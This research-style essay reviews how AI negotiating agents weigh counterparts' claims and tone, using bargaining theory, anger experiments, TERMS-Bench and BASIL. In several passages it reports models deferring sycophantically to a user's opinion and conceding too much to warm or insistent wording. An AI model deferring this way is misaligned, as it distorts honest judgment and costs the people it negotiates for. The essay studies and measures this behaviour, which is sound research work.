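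Convergence to this limit is slow, though. If each side is committed with probability 5%, the seller concedes immediately only 45% of the time. At 1% the figure is 60%, and it reaches 94% only when the probability is one in a million. In many markets, sellers with fixed prices are far more common than one in a million, and sales programs with a hard floor may be too. The limit result is therefore a poor guide to these markets, and an agent there needs to know which prices sellers actually refuse to change. The result also predicts agreement at the start, so it is of little use to an agent whose counterpart has already refused for a week.

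*Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (Wolitzky, 2012) examines how much a bargainer can secure without assuming that the two sides correctly anticipate each other's behaviour. The bargainer announces a demand and has some chance of becoming bound by it. A rational opponent may believe anything about what the bargainer will do if it is not bound. With a 1 in 10 chance of commitment, the bargainer can guarantee itself 30% of the surplus, and with a 1 in 1,000 chance it can guarantee 13%. It does this by demanding that share plus compensation for any delay. In the $60 example, a seller with a 1 in 10 chance of being committed could count on $18, compared with the $30 it earns on average when both sides play Abreu and Gul's equilibrium.

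## What an angry, warm or insistent tone conveys

In most bargaining models, a refusal means the same thing whether the seller is calm or furious. People respond differently to calm and furious refusals, and they may be right to. A seller whose cost is $80 has more reason to resent an offer of $60 than a seller whose cost is $40, so real annoyance could be evidence of a high cost. The annoyance could also just make the buyer uncomfortable enough to pay more.

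### Experiments with angry counterparts

*The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) reports the best-known experiments on this question, and *Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes them in more detail. In the first experiment, 128 students in Amsterdam each played a seller of mobile phones and bargained by computer over price, warranty and service. The buyer was a program that was set to make the same six offers to everyone. Sellers earned points towards a prize of about $40, but only if they reached a deal.

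After three of the six rounds, the seller saw a note in which the buyer supposedly explained its next offer. Some notes included angry remarks such as "this offer makes me really angry", others included happy ones such as "I am happy with this offer", and the rest mentioned no emotion. Over all the rounds, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points with the angry buyer, 173 with the neutral one and 122 with the happy one. Sellers who faced the angry buyer conceded the most even though they felt angrier themselves.

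In the second experiment, with 103 students, the buyer conceded either a little or a lot, and sellers estimated its limit on a scale from 1 to 15, where higher meant tougher. When the buyer conceded little, sellers put the angry buyer's limit at 8.98 and the happy buyer's at 7.17, and they conceded 240 points to the angry buyer and 73 to the happy one. When the buyer conceded a lot, the estimates were almost equal, and the gap in concessions shrank to 42 points, which was not statistically significant. Sellers seem to have used anger as a clue mainly when the offers suggested that a good deal would be hard to get.

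But these notes differ from an ordinary angry message in two ways. The experimenters told sellers that the buyer didn't know they could see its notes, so the anger couldn't be a tactic. The notes also conveyed more than tone, because a buyer who says "I am happy with this offer" suggests that it might accept, however flatly it says so.

In the third experiment, 77 students saw the private notes and also received either angry or pleasant open messages from the buyer. When the messages were pleasant, sellers' demands averaged 465 points if the buyer was privately angry and 541 if it was privately happy. When the messages were angry, the private feeling made no significant difference (532 and 522). A buyer who was angry and said so faced demands only 9 points lower than one who was happy and said so. Angry messages also made sellers more afraid, and van Kleef argues that fear distracted them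 from the private notes. Each condition had only about 17 people, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

### Poor alternatives and faked anger

Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, proposed that anger wins concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Participants in their first experiment read about a negotiator who was or wasn't angry. In the second, pairs negotiated face to face, with one member advised to show either anger or no emotion. In both experiments, people with poor alternatives conceded more to anger, and the second suggested that this was because the angry party seemed tougher.

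A rational buyer could behave this way too. In the earlier example, where the seller's cost is either $40 or $80, a buyer with no alternative should offer $80 once the probability of a high cost passes 2/3. A buyer who can get the item elsewhere for $75 should not offer $80, whatever it believes about the seller's cost. Both buyers might learn the same thing from the seller's anger, but only the first would pay more. But fear would produce the same pattern, because people who need a deal have more reason to fear losing it.

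In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and van Kleef tested whether the anger has to be real. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It's Real* describes one of their experiments, in which 140 students watched a video of someone offering $2,400 for a used car advertised at $3,500. A third of the students saw an actor showing no emotion, a third saw him faking anger with glaring eyes and a clenched jaw, and a third saw him really angry, after he had recalled something that once angered him. The students then made a counter-offer. They asked the lowest price from the really angry buyer, whom they thought tougher, and the highest from the one faking anger, whom they didn't trust.

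The students could apparently tell real anger from faked anger. But a sincere emotion is evidence of a negotiator's limit only if the limit helped to cause it. Even the real anger came from a memory unrelated to the price of the car, so it was not evidence of what the buyer would pay.

Anger looks less effective when both negotiators are real people with money at stake. Jang and Bottom's *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* cites a review of 142 studies, of which 85% used a computer program or an accomplice as one of the parties and only 6% tied pay directly to the outcome. In the paper's first study, 156 people negotiated a software contract in pairs for cash. The researchers told some buyers to express anger and offered them a bonus of up to $2.50 for being convincing. These buyers' results differed from those of neutral buyers by about 4 cents, which was not statistically significant. Two pairs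 failed to agree at this stage, and both included a buyer who had been told to express anger.

*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which faking anger brought little immediate benefit and caused lasting disadvantages. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that earlier experiments on anger didn't allow negotiations to end in an impasse, and find that anger makes people more likely to walk away. Experiments without that option therefore tend to make anger look more profitable than it is.

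Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, combined results from 67 papers and 15,462 people. Overall, people conceded more to anger but thought less of the angry person's attitude and ability. The effects varied with culture and with which side had more power. In *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, European Americans conceded more to anger, while Asians and Asian Americans conceded less, apparently because the groups had different norms about showing it. Neuroscience News' *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays* reports that moderate anger won more than either no anger or intense anger, which seemed inappropriate.

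### Learning from anger or reacting to it

Van Kleef and Côté (2022), in *The Social Effects of Emotions*, distinguish two ways in which a display of emotion can change behaviour. People may infer something from it, such as that an angry counterpart is close to its limit. They may also react emotionally, with fear, anger of their own or dislike. Both can happen at once, but the two explanations make different predictions:

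| Situation | If people infer a limit from anger | If people react emotionally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counterpart is already conceding a lot | Anger should matter less | Anger should still matter | Van Kleef found no significant effect |
| There is little time to think | Anger should matter less | Anger should matter at least as much | Van Kleef and Côté report similar concessions to angry and happy counterparts |
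| The anger has nothing to do with the negotiation | People should ignore it | Anger should still matter | Van Kleef and Côté report a weaker effect |

These results favour inference, as does the finding that anger has more effect when it is about what the other negotiator did than about them as a person. A low offer may annoy a seller because it is below cost, but contempt for the buyer's character reveals little about cost. Smith School of Business' *How angry negotiators can do you a favour* adds that people facing an angry counterpart look for more information.

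Inference doesn't fully explain why a buyer's emotion affects sellers' concessions. In van Kleef's second experiment, when the buyer conceded little, the standardised effect of the buyer's emotion was 0.57, and it fell to 0.34 after controlling for sellers' estimates of the buyer's limit. Those estimates may also exaggerate the role of inference, because sellers gave them after the bargaining and some may have concluded from their own large concessions that the buyer was tough.

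Other findings point more clearly to an emotional reaction. Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes experiments in which people felt they had lost control when a counterpart's emotions kept changing, and conceded more as a result. Those mood swings were poor evidence of the counterpart's limit. Van Kleef and Côté describe negotiators who conceded to an angry counterpart and then secretly gave that person unpleasant tasks, because they felt mistreated. People who had only learned that a counterpart's costs were high would have little reason for revenge.

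The reaction to fake anger is harder to classify. In the car experiment, people asked for more from a buyer who faked anger than from a neutral one, so they didn't just ignore the false display. They may have resented the deception. They may also have reasoned that a buyer who has to fake toughness probably has room to pay more, which would be a sensible inference.

Worry would make a better test than anger, because the two explanations predict opposite responses to it. If a seller is worried about not finding a buyer, a buyer who infers that its position is weak should offer less, whereas a sympathetic buyer would offer more. Van Kleef and Côté report that worry can win concessions. It does so less reliably in competitive settings. A worried seller may also have high costs, so the experimenter would have to make the cause of the worry clear.

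### Why a generated tone reveals less

A person's anger can be informative because bad offers help cause it, and because many people find it hard or unpleasant to fake. Of the 37 buyers whom Jang and Bottom paid to seem angry, 11 came across as so mild that they earned no bonus. In a separate survey, most people were unwilling to fake anger in a negotiation. A bluffer who dislikes faking anger, or does it badly, will show anger less often than someone who is really angry.

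A language model can sound furious on instruction, whatever its owner's costs are. It has no involuntary physical signs, such as a clenched jaw, to reveal whether the anger is real, and its thousandth angry message takes no more effort than its first. The tone is therefore cheap talk unless something else connects it to the owner's situation.

In the example with costs of $40 and $80, the probability of a high cost starts at 0.3. Suppose 40% of high-cost human sellers get angry at an offer of $60, compared with 10% of low-cost ones. Anger then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of a high cost to 0.63. Now suppose the sellers use AI agents, and 40% of sellers at each cost level tell their agents to sound angry. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the buyer should ignore the anger.

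Sometimes, though, an agent's tone does reflect its owner's real feelings. An owner who can't afford another loss may write furious instructions, and the agent's messages may sound furious too. If a quarter of agents convey their owners' real reactions and the rest follow instructions as before, anger has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raises the probability of a high cost only to 0.35. But if the other agents are always polite, every angry message reflects a real reaction, and the ratio is 4 again. An angry message from an agent can therefore be good evidence as long as few owners ask for one. It will stop being good evidence if buying agents reward it, because any owner can add "sound angry" to the instructions.

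Even a real emotion may be a reason to concede less. A selling agent's messages may sound urgent because the owner has to clear a warehouse by Friday. A seller in a hurry loses more by waiting, so the buying agent should expect the seller to accept a lower price. The urgency would justify a higher offer only if it came from something like a rival bid, which the buying agent should try to verify.

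A stern tone can also be credible if it makes backing down more damaging. *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* (Özyurt, 2016) models a dispute in which each side chooses a hawkish or dovish tone at the start, and a hawkish tone increases the harm a side suffers if it gives in later. Public threats work this way because a leader who retreats from them is embarrassed. In this model, a hawkish tone can help only if a side can end the dispute with an act that also hurts itself, such as a strike or a war. In one version, the two sides are otherwise alike, each has a 10% chance of being truly resolved, and only one can choose its tone. That side should choose the hawkish tone if its loss from such an act would be less than nine times the value of the prize, and the dovish tone if the loss would be greater. An AI seller in a private chat usually has no audience, so it can retreat from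 an angry message without embarrassment.

### Tone between AI negotiators

Bianchi and colleagues provided an early test of tone between AI negotiators with NegotiationArena, a platform they introduced in 2024. *The Price of Thought*, by Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, reports that models could get better results by expressing desperation, and that aggressive language could also change outcomes substantially. A seller might reasonably give some weight to a desperate buyer's claim that it has very little money, since that implies a low limit. But if the buyer says it badly needs the item, it is admitting to a weak position, and a seller who cuts the price in response is probably not responding to evidence about the buyer's limit.

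Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT later studied tone on a much larger scale. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes their competition, in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents that conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. The competition took place in February 2025, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, so its models are well behind today's. The agents bargained over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

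Warm agents generally did better than ruthless ones, although many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, which limited its gains. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It reached agreements and claimed a good share of the value. Walsh reports that dominance helped agents claim value, but aggressive agents more often reached an impasse.

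The results don't show that agents conceded more because a counterpart was warm. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gains $20 per deal, while a ruthless one closes 50% and gains $30 per deal. The warm agent averages $18 per negotiation and the ruthless one $15, despite the warm agent's worse terms. Experiments with people on the effects of happiness would predict worse terms for an agent that seems pleased with an offer, though an agent can be friendly without seeming pleased.

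It is also unclear whether the agents that walked away were right to. They were if "The Art of the Deal" made offers worse than no deal. If they turned down profitable offers because of its tone, they lost money by punishing the aggressor, not by deferring to it. Each entrant chose a whole strategy, so warm and ruthless agents may have differed in their offers as well as their tone. To measure the effect of tone alone, an experimenter would have to keep the offers and claims the same and change only their wording.

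Curhan suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other treats it coldly. Sinaceur and Tiedens found that alternatives matter in a similar way for people. An AI agent that stays and pays more in that position may do so only because it has no better option, so a test for deference also has to control what the agent would get by leaving.

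## Calculating how much an ideal observer would concede

A researcher who says that an agent conceded too much needs a figure for how much it should have conceded. Comparing models with people doesn't provide that figure. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports negotiations in which people opened near $230,000, the midpoint between the two sides' limits, while AI buyers opened at $225,000. The paper treats the lower openings as a failure to assert value. But $225,000 was the lowest price the seller would accept, so opening there might equally be good bargaining.

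An ideal observer supplies the missing figure. It is a calculated benchmark that starts with the agent's information, updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best available offer. A researcher can compute it in five steps:

1. List the types of counterpart the agent might face, and give each a starting probability.
2. Specify how likely each type is to send each message and make each offer.
3. Update the probabilities after every message and offer.
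4. Find the offer with the highest expected payoff, given those probabilities, the rounds left and what the agent would get by leaving.
5. Compare the agent's actual offer with that one.

In the earlier example, the item is worth $100 to the agent, and the seller's cost is $40 with probability 0.7 and $80 otherwise. Step 4 was easy there because the agent had only one offer left. With more rounds, the researcher works backwards, using dynamic programming. The researcher first finds the best final offer, and what it earns, for every belief the agent might hold in the last round. The researcher then uses those earnings as the value of reaching the last round to choose the best offer in the round before, and repeats this process back to the opening offer.

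### Two measures of excess

An agent can go wrong in what it offers or in what it believes, so it helps to measure the two separately. For a buying agent:

excess concession = (agent's offer − ideal observer's offer) ÷ average surplus

excess belief change = change in the agent's log odds − log of the likelihood ratio

The average surplus is the surplus expected before anyone speaks, which here is 0.7 × $60 + 0.3 × $20 = $48. Using the actual surplus would make the same mistake look three times as large with a high-cost seller as with a low-cost one. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so evidence should change them by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, whatever the agent believed before.

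Suppose every seller says "I can't take less than $80", and the agent responds by offering $80. The claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 (logarithm 0), so the best offer is still $40. The agent's excess concession is $40 ÷ $48, or 83%. If it also reports that the probability of a high cost has risen from 0.30 to 0.70, its excess belief change is 1.69, which means it treated an uninformative claim as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.4.

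The table compares this agent with others that start at 0.30. As before, 15% of low-cost sellers and all high-cost sellers refuse $60.

| What the seller did | Probability of high cost the agent then reports | Agent's next offer | Excess belief change | Excess concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the bare claim | 0.30 | $40 | 0 | 0 |
| Made the bare claim | 0.70 | $80 | 1.69 | 83% |
| Made the bare claim | 0.30 | $80 | 0 | 83% |
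| Made the bare claim | 0.60 | $40 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Refused $60 | 0.74 | $80 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused $60 | 0.30 | $40 | −1.90 | −83% |

The agent that reports 0.30 and still offers $80 is offering more than its stated belief justifies. The agent that reports 0.60 and offers $40 has too high a belief, but the error doesn't change its offer because $80 only becomes the better offer at 2/3. The agent in the last row has ignored good evidence.

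The 83% figure overstates the agent's loss from the bare claim, because high-cost sellers also accept an offer of $80. The agent's average payoff falls from $42 to $20, a loss of 46% of the average surplus. A researcher should report both this loss and the price gap.

### A counterpart with known rules

TERMS-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to apply this method to AI negotiators. The agent, as buyer or seller, bargains over a single price for up to ten rounds. Its counterpart is a program whose reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden from the agent. The researchers know the program's rules exactly, so they can calculate how likely each combination of these traits is to produce any given move.

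Under the rules, a seller's stance affects both how much it concedes and how likely it is to accept an offer. Take a seller of average urgency that has already named a price, and an agent that has recently been conceding 10% of the allowed price range per round. In the simplest setting, a conciliatory seller's next offer closes 33% of the distance to its limit, while an aggressive seller's closes only 6%. Holding firm works better with conciliatory sellers. If the agent has barely moved and in round five offers a price above the seller's limit by a tenth of the range, the probability of acceptance is about 71% for a conciliatory seller and about 50% for an aggressive one.

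These rules also determine how much a repeated price reveals. Suppose prices can run from $0 to $100, the agent has not moved, and a neutral seller has just asked for $80. If the seller's limit is $40, it will next ask for within a dollar or so of $70. If its limit is $80, it will ask for $80 again. A repeated $80 is therefore almost conclusive evidence of a real limit. But if the agent has been giving up 16% or more of the price range per round, an aggressive seller with a limit of $40 stops conceding, and about half the time it repeats exactly the same price. The likelihood ratio of a repeated price from a seller known to be aggressive is then only about 2. An agent that concedes quickly should learn less from its counterpart's firmness, because its own concessions may have caused that firmness.

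The counterpart's words never alter its price. The program first sets an action and a price, then picks a tone (positive, neutral or negative) based on stance and a posture (concede, hold or pressure) based mainly on stance, the deadline and how far the counterpart has just moved. GPT-5.2 then writes a message to match. It doesn't receive the counterpart's limit, so if it wrote "I can't go lower", it would not be reporting that limit.

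Zhang and colleagues created six families of counterpart, which differ in how they bargain and in what their messages reveal:

| Family | How it bargains | What its messages convey |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly according to its hidden type | Informative about stance |
| Taciturn | Same as Candid | Always neutral and firm |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the agent's recent concessions | Informative about stance |
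| Strategic | Same as Expressive | Always neutral and firm |
| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with noisy prices | Weakly informative |
| Adversarial | Plays hardball, and is aggressive 80% of the time | Always negative and pressing |

In the Candid and Expressive families, tone is strong evidence of stance. Under the default settings, about 75% of a conciliatory counterpart's messages are positive, compared with 25% of a neutral one's and 2% of an aggressive one's. A single positive message should raise the probability that the counterpart is conciliatory from 0.33 to 0.73. A second should raise it to 0.90, because the program chooses each message's tone separately, which makes repetition more informative than it usually is with a person.

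The researchers use the same rules to compute the exact posterior after each move and to find the best policy by dynamic programming. Unlike the agents, this reference policy has direct access to the tone and posture labels and uses the starting beliefs and likelihoods of the family it faces. Some of an agent's shortfall against it therefore reflects missing information rather than error.

### What 13 models earned

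Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, 100 for every combination of family and situation. A deal was possible in two of the three situations, one of which had an unusually urgent counterpart, and in the third no price suited both sides. Twelve models closed more than 93% of the possible deals but kept between 52% and 69% of the surplus, with Claude Opus 4.6 keeping the most. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals and kept only 52% of the surplus, so a high rate of agreement is a poor sign of good bargaining. The older GPT-4o-mini kept 19%, less than the 27% kept by a fixed rule that gave up 1% of its remaining room in each offer. No model got above 77% of the reference policy's surplus.

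Zhang and colleagues then compared the families with informative messages (Candid and Expressive) with the two families that bargain by the same rules but always sound neutral and firm. Every model earned less when the messages were informative. The losses ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or from about $0.50 to $3.80 in a negotiation with $60 to divide. For nine of the 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the loss excluded zero.

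Extra information can't reduce an ideal observer's expected payoff, because the observer can always ignore it. An agent that ignored the messages would have earned about the same from both groups, so these agents must have responded to the wording and lost money by doing so, as social deference would predict. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour brittle. If they are right about warmth, the agents did the opposite of what the evidence warranted. A warm message in these families usually comes from a conciliatory counterpart, and holding firm works best with conciliatory counterparts.

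The comparison doesn't prove deference. The messages contained real information about stance, so an agent may have tried to use it and drawn the wrong conclusion, for instance that a friendly seller would reward generosity. Lost surplus can also come from missed deals, although high agreement rates suggest that price was the larger problem for most models. The comparison families also sent messages, and their steady, firm tone may have encouraged agents to be firm too. In that case, part of the difference arose because those messages helped agents, not because the informative ones hurt them. Finally, tone and stance varied together in the informative families, so the comparison can't show how an agent would treat the same counterpart if it spoke differently.

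The Adversarial family was the least profitable for most agents, but this is weaker evidence about pressure, because its counterparts also bargained harder.

How much the agents lost from informative messages also depended on what else they could see. In a version based on the price histories of 831 Amazon products, agents knew what the product was and what it usually sold for. For all eleven models tested in this version, the effect of informative messages shifted in the agents' favour, by a median of 0.040 of the surplus. The public price seems to have given the agents a better guide than tone.

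Small differences in bargaining added up when Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a business to run. Over 192 purchasing scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule. Claude still missed 29% of the feasible profit. When the researchers chained deals together and charged operating costs, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions.

### Giving agents the right answer

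If agents conceded too much because they misjudged their counterparts, correct beliefs should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the two conditions described earlier, which gave the agent either the correct probabilities or the counterpart's true type. The probabilities were summarized every round as the expected limit, a 90% range for it and the probability of each stance. The table shows how much of the original gap to the reference policy each step closed. The shares add up to 100%, and some were calculated by subtracting the reported figures from that total.

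| Model | Supplying the correct probabilities | Then revealing the true type | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Giving the models the correct probabilities helped little, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with them. Revealing the counterpart's true type helped the three stronger models much more, but GPT-4o-mini still bargained poorly. Most of the stronger models' gain comes from the extra information rather than from correcting their mistakes, because even a perfect reasoner would earn more if it knew the counterpart's limit. The reference policy has to infer the type, which helps to explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could beat it when given the type.

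For every frontier model, the error in its reported beliefs stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, although each round brought new evidence. Errors about stance made up the largest part. The small benefit therefore doesn't show that the agents' own beliefs were accurate. More accurate beliefs also didn't reliably go with better results. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but ranked ninth by surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and ranked fifth. Some agents apparently couldn't turn a probability into a price.

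### Checking an agent against its own probabilities

A researcher who studies real sellers won't know how often bluffers make a given claim. BASIL, the framework by Atwell and colleagues, doesn't need this figure because it tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. It elicits four probabilities from the model: that a hypothesis is true, that the evidence would appear if it were true, that the evidence would appear if it were false, and that the hypothesis is true given the evidence. The fourth can be calculated from the other three using Bayes' rule. Any difference between the calculated value and the model's answer is an error by the model's own standards, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

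To measure sycophancy, the researchers ask for the last probability again after adding an opinion, attributed to either a named third party or the user, that the hypothesis is true. A third party's opinion may be real evidence, so they count as sycophancy only the further shift that occurs when the opinion is the user's. The tasks included forecasting how other people's negotiations would end.

All six models in the main comparison shifted further towards the user's opinion than towards a third party's. The extra shift in log odds ranged from 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (multiplying the odds by about 1.07) to 1.163 for the smallest Llama model (about 3.2). GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.323 when a third party held the opinion and by only 0.075 more when the user did. Without the third-party comparison, the whole 0.398 shift would have been attributed to the user holding the opinion.

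The overall effect of deference on Bayesian error can be misleading because deference can correct a model that moves too little. The user's opinion increased GPT-4o-mini's error by 0.097 when the model had already moved too far on the evidence, and reduced it by 0.104 when the model had moved too little. Across all cases, these effects almost cancelled out, leaving a change of −0.012.

Applying BASIL to bargaining would require several changes:

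- *The claim is the evidence.* Atwell and colleagues calculate the correct answer without giving the added opinion any weight. In a negotiation, the counterpart's claim may deserve some weight, so the researcher must ask how likely high-cost and low-cost sellers would be to make it.
- *The speaker has an interest.* A neutral broker who says that the seller's limit is $80 deserves more trust than the seller does, so a third party is no longer a fair control. A better one might be to show the model the same seller making the same claim to somebody else.
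- *Evidence accumulates.* Each round's final belief becomes the next round's starting belief, and the researcher must ask how likely the next statement is from a seller that has already made the earlier ones.
- *The belief leads to an offer.* The researcher also has to check whether the offer is the best one given the agent's stated belief.

Asking an agent how often bluffers say "I can't go lower" could make the agent more suspicious. Asking separate copies of the model instead would avoid influencing the negotiation.

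A consistent agent can still be gullible. Suppose it starts with a 0.30 probability that the seller has a high cost, and thinks that 95% of high-cost sellers would claim an $80 limit but only 10% of low-cost sellers would. After hearing the claim, it should raise that probability to 0.80 and offer $80. BASIL would find no error, even if every low-cost seller in that market makes the claim. TERMS-Bench would be more likely to expose the mistake, because the researchers know how its counterparts behave.

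Models vary in how well they do on such tests. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) finds that models approximate Bayes' rule well by default, with predictable deviations. The error also depends on how the question is asked. In the study by Atwell and colleagues, it averaged 0.31 when they asked for a probability directly and 0.43 when they asked how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true.

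### People, language models and Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares how people, language models and programs that use Bayes' rule (Bayesian agents) play the same bargaining game. The 216 people played for money in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other colour. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all. The researchers then replayed the games with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Bayesian agents.

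The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%, but they reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and more of their proposals would have left the models themselves worse off. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

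Players couldn't send messages in this game, so firm language can't explain the models' generosity. An agent that pays too much after a seller insists might have paid too much anyway. To measure the effect of insistence, a researcher has to subtract the excess concession that the same agent makes when nobody insists. Qian and colleagues tested 2024 models and never paired a model with a person or a Bayesian agent, so newer models in mixed groups may behave differently.

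The Bayesian agents' success also depended on whom they played. They assumed that every player accepts any trade that brings an immediate gain, which was true of the other Bayesian agents. A shrewder player could exploit this assumption. Suppose a player values red chips at $0.30 but refuses one green chip for one red, hoping to get two. The Bayesian agents would conclude that red chips are worth at least $0.50 to that player, and no later evidence could make them reconsider the true value. In the example with the $40 and $80 sellers, an agent making the same assumption would take any refusal of $60 as proof that the seller's cost is $80.

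### Objections to the standard

The accuracy of an ideal observer's judgments depends on its assumptions about the counterpart. The negotiating agents in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) use Bayesian inference but assume truthful signalling, so they could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still believe a bluff. In TERMS-Bench, a neutral seller with plenty of room to lower its price almost never repeats that price to an agent that isn't changing its own offer, and no counterpart ends the negotiation over an offer it could profitably accept. These assumptions are debatable because real sellers do both. An agent that learned to suit the benchmark might trust real refusals too much and end up in more failed negotiations.

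Researchers can limit this problem by trying a range of assumptions and calling a concession excessive only if it is excessive under all of them. By the thresholds worked out earlier, offering $80 after the bare claim is excessive unless more than 79% of low-cost sellers are too honest to make that claim, and few researchers would expect that much honesty from strangers haggling over a price. The verdict on offering $80 after the seller refuses $60 depends on whether more than about 21% of low-cost sellers would refuse, so researchers should leave it open until they have data on real sellers.

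Another check requires no model of how sellers behave. Suppose the agent knows that 30% of sellers have high costs. If it updates correctly, its final estimates of the probability that a seller has high costs must average 0.30 over many sellers. In the example, the probability falls to 0 for the 59.5% of sellers who accept $60 and rises to 0.74 for the 40.5% who refuse, which averages 0.30. If every seller claims a high cost and the agent moves to 0.70 each time, it must be overreacting. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies related tests to language models searching for the best candidates in experiments. It finds that they overreacted to new data rather than clinging to their starting beliefs. The averaging check can miss errors that cancel out, such as believing bluffers too much and honest sellers too little.

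Another difficulty is that sellers' behavior depends on what they expect the agent to do. If low-cost sellers expect $80 after refusing $60, they will all refuse, and the agent learns nothing from a refusal. If they expect $40, only high-cost sellers will refuse. When waiting costs nothing, the equilibrium is for about 21% of low-cost sellers to refuse and for the agent to respond with $80 half the time. The agent then earns the same on average from offering $40 or $80, so neither offer is a mistake in a single negotiation. Excessive concession would be visible only over many negotiations, if the agent offered $80 much more than half the time.

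Cheap talk can make matters worse by creating several equilibria. In the earlier double auction, "not keen" was informative in one equilibrium, but there is always another in which both sides ignore all talk. Bayes' rule can't determine which one the parties are in. A program with fixed rules, as in TERMS-Bench, removes the ambiguity because it never adapts to the agent. But a good score against such a program doesn't show how the agent would do against sellers who learn what makes it pay.

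Another objection to the measure of excess belief change is that an agent's stated beliefs may have little to do with its offers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what three open-weight models reported about hidden facts in games with what a simple statistical model could read from their internal activity. The internal readings were more accurate in four of five tests. In repeated games, updates to these internal beliefs started close to Bayes' rule, but by round ten they were too small and their correlation with the correct updates had fallen by more than half.

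The models also made poor use of their beliefs. In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have earned more by choosing the best action for its internal belief, and the same pattern held for stated beliefs. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the internal activity to suggest a different opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The internal beliefs therefore influenced choices, but only weakly. However, the researchers trained their readings on the true answers, so the readings may have included information that the model never treated as a belief.

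Other evidence suggests a closer link between stated beliefs and actions. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, the beliefs a second model inferred from the first model's written reasoning matched the experiments the first model chose. The first model wrote its reasoning before choosing, whereas Sobotka and colleagues asked for an action with no written reasoning, which may account for some of the difference. A negotiating agent's stated belief is probably more useful when the agent reasons in writing before making an offer. Even then, a researcher can test the link by supplying a different probability and checking whether the price changes as it should.

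## Experiments that vary credibility and tone separately

When an angry seller shows an invoice and the agent raises its offer, either the invoice or the anger could be the cause. A researcher can separate the two with a factorial design, which pairs every kind of evidence with every tone. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a factorial experiment of this kind on negotiation, though several studies come close. A scripted seller and a few thousand short negotiations would be enough to run such an experiment.

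### Nine combinations

The seller's cost is again $40 with probability 0.7 and $80 otherwise, and the item is worth $100 to the agent. The researcher writes the whole exchange up to the agent's last offer. The seller always asks for $80 and never lowers its price, so its offers are the same in every condition. Its evidence takes one of three forms:

| Evidence | High-cost sellers who would provide it | Low-cost sellers who would provide it | Correct probability of high cost | Best final offer |
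|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim that the cost is $80 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | $40 |
| The claim, plus a platform record of the seller turning down $60 from another buyer | 100% | 25% | 0.63 | $40 |
| The claim, plus an invoice that the platform got directly from the supplier | 90% | 2% | 0.95 | $80 |

The agent's instructions include these percentages, so the correct belief is clear. The 25% in the second row puts the correct probability just below 2/3, the point where the best offer changes. Even slight deference to tone could lead the agent to pay $80.

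Models can use figures like these. In one test, Shapira and colleagues told models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and the models followed the source more often as the percentage rose. But a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output. The invoice should therefore reach the agent in a separate message from the platform. Adding a condition in which the seller only claims to have an invoice would show whether the agent responds differently to the claim and the invoice itself.

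The seller's message opens in one of three tones:

- neutral: "This message concerns the current listing."
- warm: "Thank you so much for writing!"
- angry: "I am sick of these messages!"

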